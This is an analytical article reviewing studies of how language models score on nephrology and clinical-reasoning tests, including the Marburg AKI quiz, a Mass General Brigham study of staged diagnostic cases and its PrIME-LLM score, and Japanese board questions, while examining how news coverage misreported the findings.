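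This is fair in a test of factual knowledge. Doctors learn the thresholds from the same guideline, and a hospital that wants a quick reference tool needs one that can reproduce its contents. But a high score for recalling facts such as the definition of stage 2 AKI does not show that a model can assess a patient whose earlier creatinine is missing or whose illness fits two causes. The two case descriptions did require the models to apply some facts, but each question had a single best answer.

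### What the team measured and what it argued

The Marburg data consist of 195 answers from models and 1,845 from people, along with the participants' completion times and their guesses about the models. The article's conclusion goes further, attributing three weaknesses to language models: remaining factual errors, a lack of contextual reasoning, and performance that changes over time.

The study provides direct evidence of errors, since the models got 19 answers wrong. It doesn't show whether they hallucinated, because a model can choose the wrong option without inventing a fact, and the team scored only the choice, not any accompanying explanation. For hallucination, the study relies on other work, including a general survey by Ji and colleagues and medical studies by Omar and colleagues and by Asgari and colleagues. Its only evidence on changing performance is the small follow-up with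 new prompts, in which most models' results were stable. It has no evidence of its own on contextual reasoning, because no question tested how a model handles conflicting or incomplete findings.

Russ and colleagues give weak support for their claim that models cannot express empathy. They cite three reviews, from 2009, 2014 and 2018, on how communication and the patient-clinician relationship affect treatment. The reviews support the view that empathy matters in medicine, but they predate ChatGPT and cannot show how patients respond to a language model. In a statement Bionity published, Russ adds that a model does not see, hear or feel what troubles a person. That reasonably describes a program that receives two written cases, but the researchers did not test the claim with patients.

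The warnings may all be correct, but they don't follow from the scores. No model in the study had to question a patient, order a test or draw up its own differential diagnosis, so the Marburg test is not evidence either way about whether the models can do clinical work.

### How old the models are

The model versions in the test were a year old when the article appeared and 20 months old by December 2026. The developers of the highest-ranked systems have all since replaced those systems. In "Claude Fable 5.2 (max)", from November 2026, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked that Anthropic model first overall. The firm's "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index..." placed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models.

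The Marburg test could reveal little about these newer systems. Four of the old models already had full marks, so a better model could not score higher. The questions have also been public since April 2026, so developers may have included them in training data. A useful repeat would need new, harder questions, several runs of each model, and a group of kidney specialists for comparison.

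## The second study, from which the claim about real diagnosis came

### How two studies ended up in one headline

On 13 April 2026, eleven days after the Marburg article appeared, *JAMA Network Open* published *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a test of 21 language models on 29 textbook cases. Most of the researchers work at Mass General Brigham, a hospital network in Boston. They found that the models usually identified the illness once they had all the findings. The models did much worse at the start of a case, when they had to pick out every condition that could explain the symptoms.

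Mass General Brigham's press release, *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, reported that the models reached a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but that all of them failed to produce an appropriate differential diagnosis more than 80% of the time.

Some news outlets shortened the second figure in ways that changed its meaning. The next day, Euronews published *AI fails at primary patient diagnosis more than 80% of the time* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026), which explained in the text that the figure concerned differential diagnosis but left that out of the headline. Business Standard (2026) wrote that chatbots had "misdiagnosed" over 80% of early cases. *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, gave the same figure for "incorrect medical diagnoses" from incomplete information.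 Futurism later wrote that the models had failed to find the correct diagnosis "upward of 80 percent of the time", and called the journal "JAMA Medicine".

These versions treat an imperfect list as a wrong diagnosis. Under the study's rules, a model could list the patient's actual illness and still fail because it left out another condition or included an extra one.

On 22 April, the Chinese news agency Xinhua covered both studies in *Why can't AI serve as qualified doctors despite high test scores?* (2026). The article described the Marburg test first, then cited the American study as evidence that high scores do not guarantee clinical judgement. It distinguished the two studies by giving a date and an institution for each. But it also said that the models often could not determine the most likely cause or rule out serious disease, which goes beyond what the researchers measured.

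Pattaya Mail, an English-language news site in Thailand, probably condensed Xinhua's article, since it covered the same two studies in the same order and included the same comments from Jens Kleesiek, who directs an institute for medical AI in Essen. The text still refers to "a separate study", but the headline attributes both findings to one study. It also describes the second finding as a failure in "real-world diagnosis", although both teams used written cases.

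### Twenty-nine cases told in stages

The cases came from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work known in the United States as the Merck Manual. Independent clinical experts write the interactive teaching cases on its professional website, and peer reviewers check them. Each case gives the history of the illness, the patient's other symptoms, the examination findings and the laboratory results, with select-all questions along the way, in which any number of the options may be correct.

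Rao and colleagues sorted the questions into five domains: differential diagnosis, diagnostic testing, final diagnosis, management (treatment and follow-up) and miscellaneous reasoning. If the 72-year-old woman with vomiting and a raised creatinine were an MSD case, an early question might list ten conditions and ask which could explain her symptoms. Later questions would ask which tests she needs, what she has and how to treat her.

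The researchers gave the models each question exactly as it appears in the manual. The models replied in their own words, and each new message included the whole conversation up to that point. Each model then received the next set of findings, regardless of its answer.

Marc Succi, the study's senior author, described the test differently in TechTarget's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*. He said that the model has to order its own laboratory tests and gets information based on them. In the published method, however, a model that recommended a useless scan still received the right results at the next step. The study therefore shows whether models can recognise suitable tests, but not what would happen to a patient after a model chose badly.

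Six of the 21 models came from OpenAI, six from Google, five from Anthropic, and two each from DeepSeek and xAI. They ranged from older systems such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Nine were also in the Marburg study, if the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as the same model.

Rao and colleagues ran their analyses between January and December 2025. They disabled web search and left optional reasoning settings off to measure the basic models. They did not score models that cannot read images on questions that depended on an X-ray or similar image.

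Each model went through every case three times. The total was 16,254 responses, which is 258 per model in each run, or about nine per case. This total is far larger than the 195 model answers in Marburg, but it covers only 29 patients. Repeating the cases shows whether a model is consistent, but not how it would handle a new one.

### How medical students scored the answers

Nine medical students on the team compared the responses with the manual's answer key. Because the models wrote free text, the students first had to decide which printed options each response matched, which sometimes takes judgement. If a model writes that an inflammatory reaction to ibuprofen is "possible but unlikely", one student might count it as part of the model's list and another might not.

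Only one student scored each response. The same group was more careful in its earlier study, *Assessing the Utility of ChatGPT Throughout the Entire Clinical Workflow*, where two people scored every output independently and then agreed on a result. In the new study, different students usually scored a model's three runs, and the models' scores varied little from run to run, so one unusually harsh or generous student is unlikely to have distorted the results much. But if all nine students read hedged answers the same way, the agreement between runs would not reveal it.

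### Overall accuracy and the PrIME-LLM score

The models' overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%. Rao and colleagues argue that such an average can hide a serious weakness in one domain, so they created a second measure, the Proportional Index of Medical Evaluation for LLMs, or PrIME-LLM. PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. According to Mass General Brigham, GPT-5 also scored 0.78.

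To calculate PrIME-LLM, the researchers draw five lines from a central point at equal angles, one for each domain. They mark the model's accuracy on each line and connect the marks to make a five-sided shape. The score is the area of that shape divided by the area for a model with 100% accuracy in every domain.

The shape consists of five triangles, and the area of each is proportional to the product of the two accuracies on its sides. The score is therefore the average product of neighbouring accuracies. With *d* for differential diagnosis, *t* for testing, *f* for final diagnosis, *m* for management and *q* for miscellaneous questions, it is:

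(*dt* + *tf* + *fm* + *mq* + *qd*) ÷ 5

A model with the same accuracy *x* in all five domains gets a PrIME-LLM score of *x*², so 90% accuracy gives 0.81 and 81% gives 0.66. PrIME-LLM scores therefore look worse than ordinary accuracy even when a model has no weak domain.

| Measure | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Overall accuracy squared | 0.66 | 0.81 |
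| PrIME-LLM | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Squaring accounts for most of the difference between the two published measures. The remaining two or three points could reflect uneven performance, but they could also arise because PrIME-LLM weights each domain equally, while overall accuracy gives more weight to domains with more questions. Squaring also increases the gaps between models, which explains much of the "wider separation" that Rao and colleagues present as an advantage of their measure.

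The PrIME-LLM score penalises uneven performance only slightly. A model with 94% in four domains and 50% in the fifth averages 85.2% and scores 0.718, while a perfectly balanced model with the same average would score 0.726. The order of the domains also affects the score. A model with 100% in three domains and 50% in the other two scores 0.60 if the weak domains are apart, but 0.65 if they are adjacent, slightly more than the 0.64 of a model with 80% in every domain. In the study, the weakest domains were differential diagnosis and diagnostic testing, which are adjacent in the researchers' list.

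PrIME-LLM ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean identical rankings), so a hospital choosing between these models would have learned little extra from it. A hospital looking for a model's weak domain would do better to check the five accuracies separately.

### Which models did best

The leading group consisted of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both of Google's Gemini 3.0 models, Claude 4.5 Opus and Grok 4. Many of the differences between them were not statistically significant. Gemini 1.5 Flash is last in the article's abstract, but Claude 3.5 Haiku has the lowest PrIME-LLM scores in the results section.

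The Marburg scores predicted this ranking poorly, which is another reason not to choose a model by them. GPT-4.5 tied for last place in Marburg but was among the leaders on the American cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had full marks in Marburg but were near the bottom here.

Reasoning models averaged 0.76 on PrIME-LLM, compared with 0.67 for the others. Taking square roots of these scores gives a difference of roughly five percentage points in accuracy, and the team found a difference of four points when it analysed individual questions. Reasoning ability may not explain the whole difference, because the reasoning models were also generally newer. The team also left optional reasoning settings off, which makes the comparison less clear. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, counted as a reasoning model although users have to switch on its extended reasoning.

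The evidence on images is also mixed. Seven of the 18 models that can read images did significantly better on questions with a picture than on text-only questions, and the rest showed no significant difference. According to Mass General Brigham's press release, most models improved when they received laboratory results and imaging, but Rao and colleagues call the gains from images "limited and inconsistent". They also compared different questions, so the ones with pictures may have been easier.

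### Why an 80% failure rate can hide a mostly correct list

The 80% figure comes from a third measure, the failure rate, which is the share of questions on which a model missed a correct option or chose an incorrect one.

This rule is harsher on questions with more options. Suppose a question has ten options and a model judges each one correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets all ten right on about 20% of such questions (0.85¹⁰) and fails the other 80%.

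| Options judged correctly | Questions with all ten right | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 20% | 80% |
| 90% | 35% | 65% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% |

The table is only an illustration. The article does not state how many options the questions had, and with five options, 85% accuracy would produce a failure rate of 56%. Real errors also tend to cluster. A model that misunderstands one case may get six options wrong and then make no mistakes in the next, so there would be more perfect answers than the table shows.

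The rule also gives very different mistakes the same mark. For the woman with AKI, the correct choices might be the five conditions on her doctor's list, from dehydration to a blockage. A model that left out the blockage would fail, and so would one that chose all five and added a sixth, or one that chose five irrelevant diseases. Leaving out the blockage could mean that nobody orders an ultrasound scan, while adding a sixth condition might lead to an unnecessary blood test.

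Final-diagnosis questions are easier to answer perfectly under this rule. When only one disease fits, a model that identifies it can reject all the others and so get every option right. The answer is also usually less open to dispute. Experts can disagree about whether an unlikely condition belongs on an early list of possible diagnoses, and a model whose list differed from the manual's would fail.

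Other researchers have proposed fairer ways to score such lists. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) describes one called H-DDx, which gives partial credit for a diagnosis closely related to the right one. Under the paper's own rubric, a list gets the lowest mark if it omits a critical or dangerous condition for which there was already evidence. Lists are scored on what was known at that point in the case, so a sensible list doesn't lose marks just because the eventual diagnosis wasn't at the top.

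### How much weaker the early lists were

Differential diagnosis was still the weakest domain when the researchers gave partial credit, so strict scoring did not create the problem. Their statistical analysis estimated how accuracy in each domain differed from accuracy on diagnostic-testing questions:

| Domain | Difference from diagnostic testing |
|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | +13 points |
| Miscellaneous reasoning | +8 points |
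| Management | +5 points |
| Differential diagnosis | −8 points |

Accuracy was therefore 21 points lower for differential diagnosis than for final diagnosis. The accuracy figures must include some partial credit, though the article does not give the exact rule. Without partial credit, a failure rate above 80% would mean an accuracy below 20%, and the gap would be around 40 points or more.

A medical commentary on the website Peter Attia MD reports accuracies of around 75% for differential diagnosis and about 85–95% for final diagnosis and management. On the strict measure, it reports failure rates above 80% for differential diagnosis and below 40% for final diagnosis.

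| Measure | Differential diagnosis | Final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with partial credit | About 75% | About 85–95% |
| Failure rate without partial credit | Above 80% | Below 40% |

The two figures in the press release probably come from different rows of this table. The success rate above 90% for final diagnosis fits the measure with partial credit, while the 80% failure rate for differential diagnosis comes from the strict measure. Combining them makes the contrast look larger than it is on either measure. Iraola Iribarren reports success rates for final diagnosis from around 60% to over 90%, depending on the model, a range that matches the strict measure.

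Sources also differ on whether every model's failure rate for differential diagnosis exceeded 80%. The press release and the commentary say that every model's did. Rao and colleagues write only that failure rates were "often exceeding 0.80".

An accuracy of 75% is still a weakness, because a doctor who relied on such a list would regularly miss a condition worth checking or look for one that didn't fit. Failure rates on these questions were highest in cases about young and middle-aged adults, but with only 29 cases in total, each age group had few patients. Some cases were hard for models from every developer, which suggests that the problem wasn't confined to one company's training methods.

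### Whether models settle on one answer too early

Rao and colleagues explain the gap by saying that doctors keep several possibilities open and refine the list as findings arrive, while language models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at Mount Sinai Health in New York, who was not involved in the study, offered a related explanation in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is a chatbot your doctor?* (2026). He thinks chatbots mostly match patterns, which works poorly when information is scarce.

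Either explanation could be right, but the published scores are not enough to confirm it. If the models were settling too early, their lists should have been too short, but the article does not report how many conditions they chose or whether they lost more marks for omissions than for additions. Succi worries about both kinds of error. In Medical Economics' *Can AI think like a physician?* (2026), he gives an example of a list that is too long, asking whether a model might delay a stroke patient's care by working through possibilities "that should not have been there".

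The final diagnoses are also hard to reconcile with a strong version of the claim. A model that had committed to one disease at the start should have trouble revising its diagnosis later, yet the models did best at the end of the cases. They may have committed early and then updated easily, or they may never have committed to a diagnosis early on and just chosen the wrong options from a long list.

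Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues tested this more directly in a later study, *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026). They gave 32 models 20 difficult cases of blood cancer. The models had to request information one item at a time, over three rounds, before giving a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Another language model marked the answers, and the team checked its marking against an experienced blood specialist's.

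All 32 models did worst on differential reasoning, averaging 43.6%, compared with 66.6% on diagnosis. This 23-point gap is close to the 21-point gap in the Boston study. Because the two studies used different cases, formats and scoring, the similarity makes the basic finding much more credible.

Braitsch and colleagues also found signs that models stop looking too soon. The average number of requests fell from 7.5 in the first round to 1.8 in the third, when the models obtained about a quarter of the available information. In 323 cases, a model's first diagnosis was wrong or incomplete, and in 212 of these it was still not fully correct by the last round. But the last round required a much more precise answer, including the genetic subtype of the cancer, so some of these models had identified the right disease without the required detail. Models also differed widely in how often they corrected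 early errors. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its errors, while Qwen3 Next 80b corrected one of 14.

The researchers then examined 1,008 records of the models' written reasoning and identified an error of any kind in only 8.8% of them. Premature closure (accepting a diagnosis before checking it properly) was among the most common errors, but with so few errors overall, these results do not show that the models usually jump to conclusions. The models may still diagnose poorly despite the low error rate, because reasoning that looks sound step by step can end in an incomplete diagnosis.

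In simulated conversations with patients, models often had the opposite problem. For *MedRoundsQA* (2026), researchers sorted by hand 943 failed consultations by GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In 40% of them, the model hedged or gave general advice about further tests even after it had gathered enough evidence to name a diagnosis. In another 30%, it never asked the few questions that human reviewers considered decisive, such as whether a patient with possible heart failure gets breathless when lying down. In 13%, it gave a broad diagnosis when the evidence supported a more specific one.

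More than one study therefore supports the finding that models have trouble with the early part of a diagnosis, but the reason is still uncertain. Some models stop asking questions too soon and others fail to settle on a diagnosis, and a hospital would need different safeguards for each. It could require a model that stops too soon to list the dangerous alternatives, but the same rule might make an indecisive model even less useful.

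### Public cases and no doctors for comparison

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have seen the cases during training, because the MSD Manual is publicly available. Succi told Medical Economics that the team had used the same questions in February 2023, about two years before the new tests began. If the models did see the cases, that casts more doubt on their good results for final diagnosis than on their poor results for differential diagnosis. A model might have memorized a patient's final diagnosis without memorizing which other conditions the manual accepts at the first stage.

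Succi also said that differential diagnosis had improved little in the three years since the first study. Overall performance has improved more clearly. ChatGPT 3.5 made accurate decisions 72% of the time in the earlier study, according to TechTarget, compared with 81–90% for the models in the new one. The two studies scored answers differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

No doctors answered the questions, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Rao and colleagues say they did not design the study to compare models with clinicians. But their explanation depends on a contrast with how doctors think, and Succi told Medical Economics that models "still cannot reason with limited information the way a doctor can". The study has no data on doctors to test this contrast.

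Doctors might also do badly under the strict rule. In the earlier ten-option example, someone who judged each option correctly 90% of the time would fail 65% of the questions. Without a human score, a reader can't tell whether a failure rate of 80% is alarming or close to what a competent doctor would get. Giving the 29 cases to a few dozen doctors, with the same answer key and scorers, would have shown which. Researchers have made such comparisons in other tests. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real-world ER patients in a new study* reports that in one of them, an OpenAI model outperformed doctors on real emergency records.

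Susana Manso García, a family doctor and member of a Spanish working group on AI in medicine, reviewed the study for Science Media Centre Spain's *AI models are still not reliable for unsupervised medical diagnosis*. She praised its systematic design and range of models, and considered the cases closer to practice than traditional multiple-choice tests. The staged format supports that comparison, but the questions were still multiple choice. She also noted that written cases leave out the conversation between doctor and patient, that scoring by medical students is partly subjective, and that few others have validated PrIME-LLM.

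The test may also have understated what the models could do in a clinic. The models had no access to guidelines, medical calculators or a search engine, and Rao and colleagues describe the results as a baseline, not the best achievable performance. Succi defends the choice by saying that patients and most primary care doctors use ordinary chatbots, not specialised medical systems. But many of those users have chatbots that can search the web, a feature the researchers switched off.

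In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewers assessed a model's advice to clinicians in African primary care. They judged that 83% of the responses considered alternative diagnoses well, 15% did so only partly and 1.6% had major gaps. These results look much more favourable than the Boston failure rates, but the two are not comparable because the tasks and scoring methods differed. The model was responding to a clinician who had already seen the patient, and it could score well by rightly agreeing with the clinician's own list. The reviewers also graded the quality of the reasoning and did not require a perfect match with an answer key.

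### What the researchers and companies advise

Rao and colleagues conclude that language models are not ready to make decisions with patients without supervision, and that the most responsible way to use them for now is on tasks with little uncertainty, supervised by a clinician. Succi's examples are visit notes, summaries, explanations for patients and billing. He is more cautious about ordering tests, renewing prescriptions and answering patients' messages, where a mistake can cause harm.

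This advice is sensible because the study can show little about safety in practice, but it rests partly on general caution. The models' answers never affected anyone's treatment, so we can't tell from the failure rates how often a poor list would have led to a wrong test or a delayed diagnosis, or how often a doctor would have noticed the problem in time.

Anthropic told The Philadelphia Inquirer that its usage policy classes medical diagnosis as high-risk and requires a qualified professional to review the output. OpenAI and Google declined to comment, and DeepSeek and xAI did not respond. Nadkarni wants outside organisations to test medical chatbots, and suggests a government regulator or a trade group with its own seal of approval could oversee them.

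## Other written tests of kidney knowledge

Language models have also taken much longer kidney exams than the Marburg test, including several written for nephrologists. A lucky guess hardly affects a score based on hundreds of questions, and most of these exams have a pass mark or specialists' scores for comparison.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-5

Miao and colleagues ran an early test with 975 multiple-choice questions from two American self-assessment programmes for nephrologists. GPT-4 answered 74% correctly, below the pass mark of 77%, according to *REFINe-ing AI’s Role in Nephrology Diagnosis* (2026), an article from NephJC, an online journal club for kidney specialists. Renal Interventions' *ChatGPT underperforms on clinical kidney disease questions* gives pass marks of 75% and 76% for the two programmes, so 77% may have been the examinees' average. GPT-4 fell short either way, even though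 the researchers scored it generously, asking each question twice and counting it as correct if either answer was right. They also left out questions with pictures.

GPT-4 scored 73% in Marburg, and other researchers got similar results. *Artificial Intelligence in Relation to Accurate Information and Tasks in Gynecologic Oncology* reports a score of 73.3% on 858 questions from one of the same programmes, and *ChatGPT performance in answering medical residency questions in nephrology* reports 79.8% on 411 Brazilian questions.

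GPT-4 scored well above the average participant in the Marburg study, but it had no such lead over doctors taking a nephrology exam. It scored about 70% on more than 1,500 questions from the Polish specialist exam, compared with about 86% for the top doctors. Toal (2025), in *Large Language Models’ Clinical Decision-Making on When to Perform a Kidney Biopsy*, describes GPT-4's exam performance as similar to the average candidate's.

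Newer models do much better on the same questions. Each year, the Japanese Society of Nephrology publishes multiple-choice questions for specialists renewing their board certification, who need at least 60% to earn credit. Noda, Yuasa and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on 209 of these questions from 2014 to 2023 in *Performance of o1 pro and GPT-4 in Self-Assessment Questions* (2025). Kitano, Masaki and colleagues tested four more models on 209 questions from the same ten years in *Performance of Reasoning and Comparator Large Language Models on Nephrology Multiple-choice Questions* (2026).

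| Model | Correct out of 209 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 107 | 51.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 131 | 62.7% |
| GPT-4o | 146 | 69.9% |
| o1 pro | 170 | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 175 | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 | 183 | 87.6% |

GPT-5's score is close to the Marburg average of 90%, but on a harder exam. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both got full marks in Marburg, and Kitano and colleagues tested them in April 2025, the same month as the model versions used in Marburg. If GPT-4o had a 69.9% chance of answering each Marburg question correctly, matching its score in Japan, its chance of a perfect score would have been about 0.5% (0.699¹⁵). For Gemini 2.0 Flash, at 62.7%, it would have been about 0.1%. The Marburg questions were therefore almost certainly easier for these models. The Marburg scores also did not reflect a large difference in ability, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored one point less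 than Gemini 2.0 Flash there but 21 percentage points more in Japan.

Only ten of the Japanese questions concerned AKI. GPT-5 got nine right, Gemini 2.5 Pro eight, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash seven each. Ten questions are too few for firm conclusions, but these scores don't suggest that AKI is unusually easy for language models.

GPT-4 has done better on easier AKI questions. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (Unger, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) reviews a study in which GPT-4 answered 39 AKI questions from a Mayo Clinic handbook, of the kind used to educate patients. Specialists in critical care nephrology rated 97% of the answers as accurate, even when the researchers varied the wording. GPT-4's scores on written kidney questions have therefore ranged from 51% to 97%, so a score like 90% means little without some idea of how hard the questions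 were.

### Recall, patient cases and pictures

Kitano and colleagues sorted the questions by whether they required recalling a fact, interpreting information or solving a problem. If models did well only by remembering facts, their scores should fall on questions that require more thought. The researchers also separated general questions from those about a patient, and questions with an image from those without. The images included microscope images of tissue, scans and diagrams.

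| Kind of question | Number | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 108 | 88.9% | 73.1% | 86.1% | 62.0% |
| Interpretation | 56 | 82.1% | 66.1% | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| Problem-solving | 45 | 91.1% | 66.7% | 86.7% | 66.7% |
| General | 111 | 88.3% | 73.9% | 85.6% | 64.0% |
| About a patient | 98 | 86.7% | 65.3% | 81.6% | 61.2% |
| No image | 169 | 89.3% | 71.6% | 83.4% | 61.5% |
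| With image | 40 | 80.0% | 62.5% | 85.0% | 67.5% |

GPT-5 did as well on problem-solving as on recall, and it scored less than two points lower when a question described a patient, compared with a drop of almost nine points for GPT-4o. These results are some of the better evidence that newer models can apply kidney knowledge, at least when the question supplies the findings and a list of answers. All four models scored lower on interpretation than on recall or problem-solving, but with only 56 interpretation questions, the differences could easily be due to chance.

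The results for questions with images are inconclusive. Both OpenAI models did about nine points worse on these questions, while both Google models did slightly better. There were only 40 of them, so GPT-5's true accuracy on them could plausibly be anywhere from 65% to 90%.

Kitano and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which they call reasoning models, clearly beat the other two. As in the Boston study, though, the reasoning models were also newer, which could explain part of the gain. The team ran each model only once. The questions are on a public website, which makes contamination a bigger concern than in Marburg. No doctors took the test alongside the models.

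All four models gave a wrong answer to the same 15 questions. If their errors had been unrelated, we would expect about 0.5 such questions in the whole set. These 15 questions make up more than half of GPT-5's 26 errors. A hospital that used one of these models to check another's answers would miss many errors, because the second model would often agree with the first.

Many of the 15 questions concerned Japanese guidelines or statistics. In one about the 2019 Japanese guidelines on high blood pressure, the models named obesity as a major risk factor, although the guidelines do not include it in their main risk categories. The models also relied on general cancer statistics when asked which cancers are most common in Japanese men on dialysis. The Marburg questions instead followed an international guideline. A model that gives every KDIGO threshold correctly could still get a national rule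 or a hospital's own protocol wrong.

The same models do better on general medicine. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5 scored 96.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.2% on 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. On the questions for nephrologists, GPT-5 scored about 9 points lower and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 13 points lower, so general exam results probably overstate a model's knowledge of a specialty.

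### Questions on which nephrologists disagree

These exams all have an official answer key, but some important decisions in kidney medicine have no agreed answer. One is whether to take a biopsy, a small sample of kidney tissue that can reveal which disease a patient has. A biopsy can guide treatment but carries a small risk of serious bleeding.

Toal and colleagues in Belfast asked 1,181 kidney doctors from 83 countries when they would perform a kidney biopsy. Seven questions described an adult with unexplained kidney problems and offered five answers, from "definitely yes" to "definitely not". Four more were about safety limits, such as the highest acceptable blood pressure. Between March and June 2024, the team put the same 11 questions to eight language models. The doctors' answers were not yet public, so the models could not have learned them.

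The team took the doctors' most common answer to each question as the standard. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each matched it on six of the 11 questions, and the other models on zero to five. The average across all eight models was 3.6. The doctors often disagreed with one another, and the share giving the most common answer ranged from 31.6% to 66.5% across the questions. Adding up these shares, a nephrologist picked at random would match the most common answer on about 5.6 of the 11 questions. The two OpenAI models therefore matched it about as often as a typical nephrologist, although GPT-4 gave two answers to two of the questions and got credit for both.

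Toal concludes that models agreed more with doctors on questions where doctors agreed with each other, but the correlation across all 11 questions is weak, at about 0.4, and chance could easily produce it with so few questions. The questions on which doctors agreed most and least do fit the conclusion. Four of the eight models matched the doctors on the minimum platelet count (platelets help blood to clot), on which two-thirds of doctors agreed. Only one model matched them on the minimum level of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, on which less than a third agreed. On the limit for a blood-clotting measure called INR, 51% of doctors chose 1.2, while all eight models chose 1.4 or 1.5, which would allow biopsies in patients with a somewhat higher risk of bleeding.

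The models also differed widely in how much risk they accepted. Toal combined the answers into a score from 0 to 44, where a higher number means a greater willingness to perform a biopsy. The doctors' most common answers gave a score of 23. MedLM, a medical model from Google, scored 11, which put it among the most cautious 1% of the doctors, while Anthropic's Claude 3 scored 34, higher than 99% of them. Counting only matches with the doctors' most common answers would have made the two models look similar, because Claude 3 matched on four questions and MedLM on five. Developers have since replaced these models, and the newer ones may well answer differently.

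The 90% in Marburg is hard to judge because a test with an answer key has to leave out questions like these. Each Marburg question had a single best answer, so the score covers only matters on which experts already agree. If the 72-year-old woman's creatinine had stayed high and misshapen red cells had appeared in her urine, her doctor might have had to decide whether a biopsy was worth the risk. The doctor could not tell from a model's score of 14 or 15 on the Marburg test whether its advice was unusually cautious or bold.

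### What happens when the answer options change

Multiple-choice questions also give test-takers help they would not have when diagnosing a patient. Someone who cannot name the disease may still recognise it in a list, or pick the option most often associated with the symptoms described.

*The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions* measured how much a list of answer options helps GPT-4. It tested the model on 191 practice questions for the British medical licensing exam, with and without the options, and repeated the test later.

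| Round | With options | Without options | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 88% | 68% | 20 points |
| Second | 94% | 82% | 12 points |

The answer options helped most with questions that required several steps, where GPT-4's score fell from 84% to 57% without them in the first round and from 95% to 80% in the second. The smaller drop in the second round suggests that the options matter less as models improve, but the later version of GPT-4 still scored 15 percentage points higher with them.

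In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, and replaced each correct option with "None of the other answers". They used only the 68 questions for which a clinician confirmed that this was now the correct choice. For the woman with AKI, the same change would remove dehydration from the list of five possible causes. A test-taker who had worked out the cause would notice that it was missing, but one who was looking for the most familiar match might choose damaged tubules.

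All six models did worse on the altered questions:

| Model | Original questions | Altered questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, lost between 26 and 37 points. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o got full marks in the Marburg study.

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasoned through the questions would have kept its score, because the medicine had not changed. Their results show that a high score can depend on a familiar set of options. However, the new questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to pattern matching. To choose "None of the other answers" with confidence, a test-taker has to reject every alternative, and people who are used to exams may hesitate to choose it. No doctors answered both versions, so we don't know how many points a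 competent human would lose. The researchers also included no questions on which "None of the other answers" was wrong, so we can't tell whether models avoid that option in general.

The two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, lost far fewer points than the others. The strongest models of 2026 might therefore lose fewer still, but their scores on ordinary exam questions don't show how far they would drop on altered ones. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Google's Gemini reached 97.4% on US licensing questions in a 2026 comparison. According to heise online's *Medicine*, these were 500 questions from MedQA, the set that Bedi and colleagues had altered, but in this comparison the correct answers were still among the options. To measure the drop, researchers would need to give the current models both versions of the same questions.

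### How often models beat people across medicine

Language models tend to do best in the kind of comparison the Marburg study made. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to help sort 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Models outperformed people in 33% of the 1,046 direct comparisons in those studies. The results depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had. NephJC's summary is that models perform better, relative to people, on tests of knowledge than in real clinical settings.

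NephJC gives the 33% as a share of studies, but Chen and colleagues counted comparisons, and one study can contain several. People did not necessarily win the other 67%, since some comparisons may have had no clear winner. The figure also combines models from almost four years of rapid progress. GPT-5 scored 36 percentage points higher than GPT-4 on the Japanese kidney questions, so an average that includes older models probably understates what current ones can do.

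The age of the models does not explain why so few researchers have tested them on actual patients. Chen and colleagues divided the studies by the kind of task:

| Kind of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |

Only 19 of the studies with real patient data were prospective randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and then follow what happens. At least a quarter of all the studies had a sample smaller than 30. Stanford Medicine's *Clinical AI has boomed* (2026) describes a different review, of more than 500 medical AI studies, in which nearly half used exam-style questions and only 5% used real patient data. The exact shares differ between the two reviews, perhaps because the reviewers selected and classified studies differently, but exam questions were more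 common than patients' records in both.

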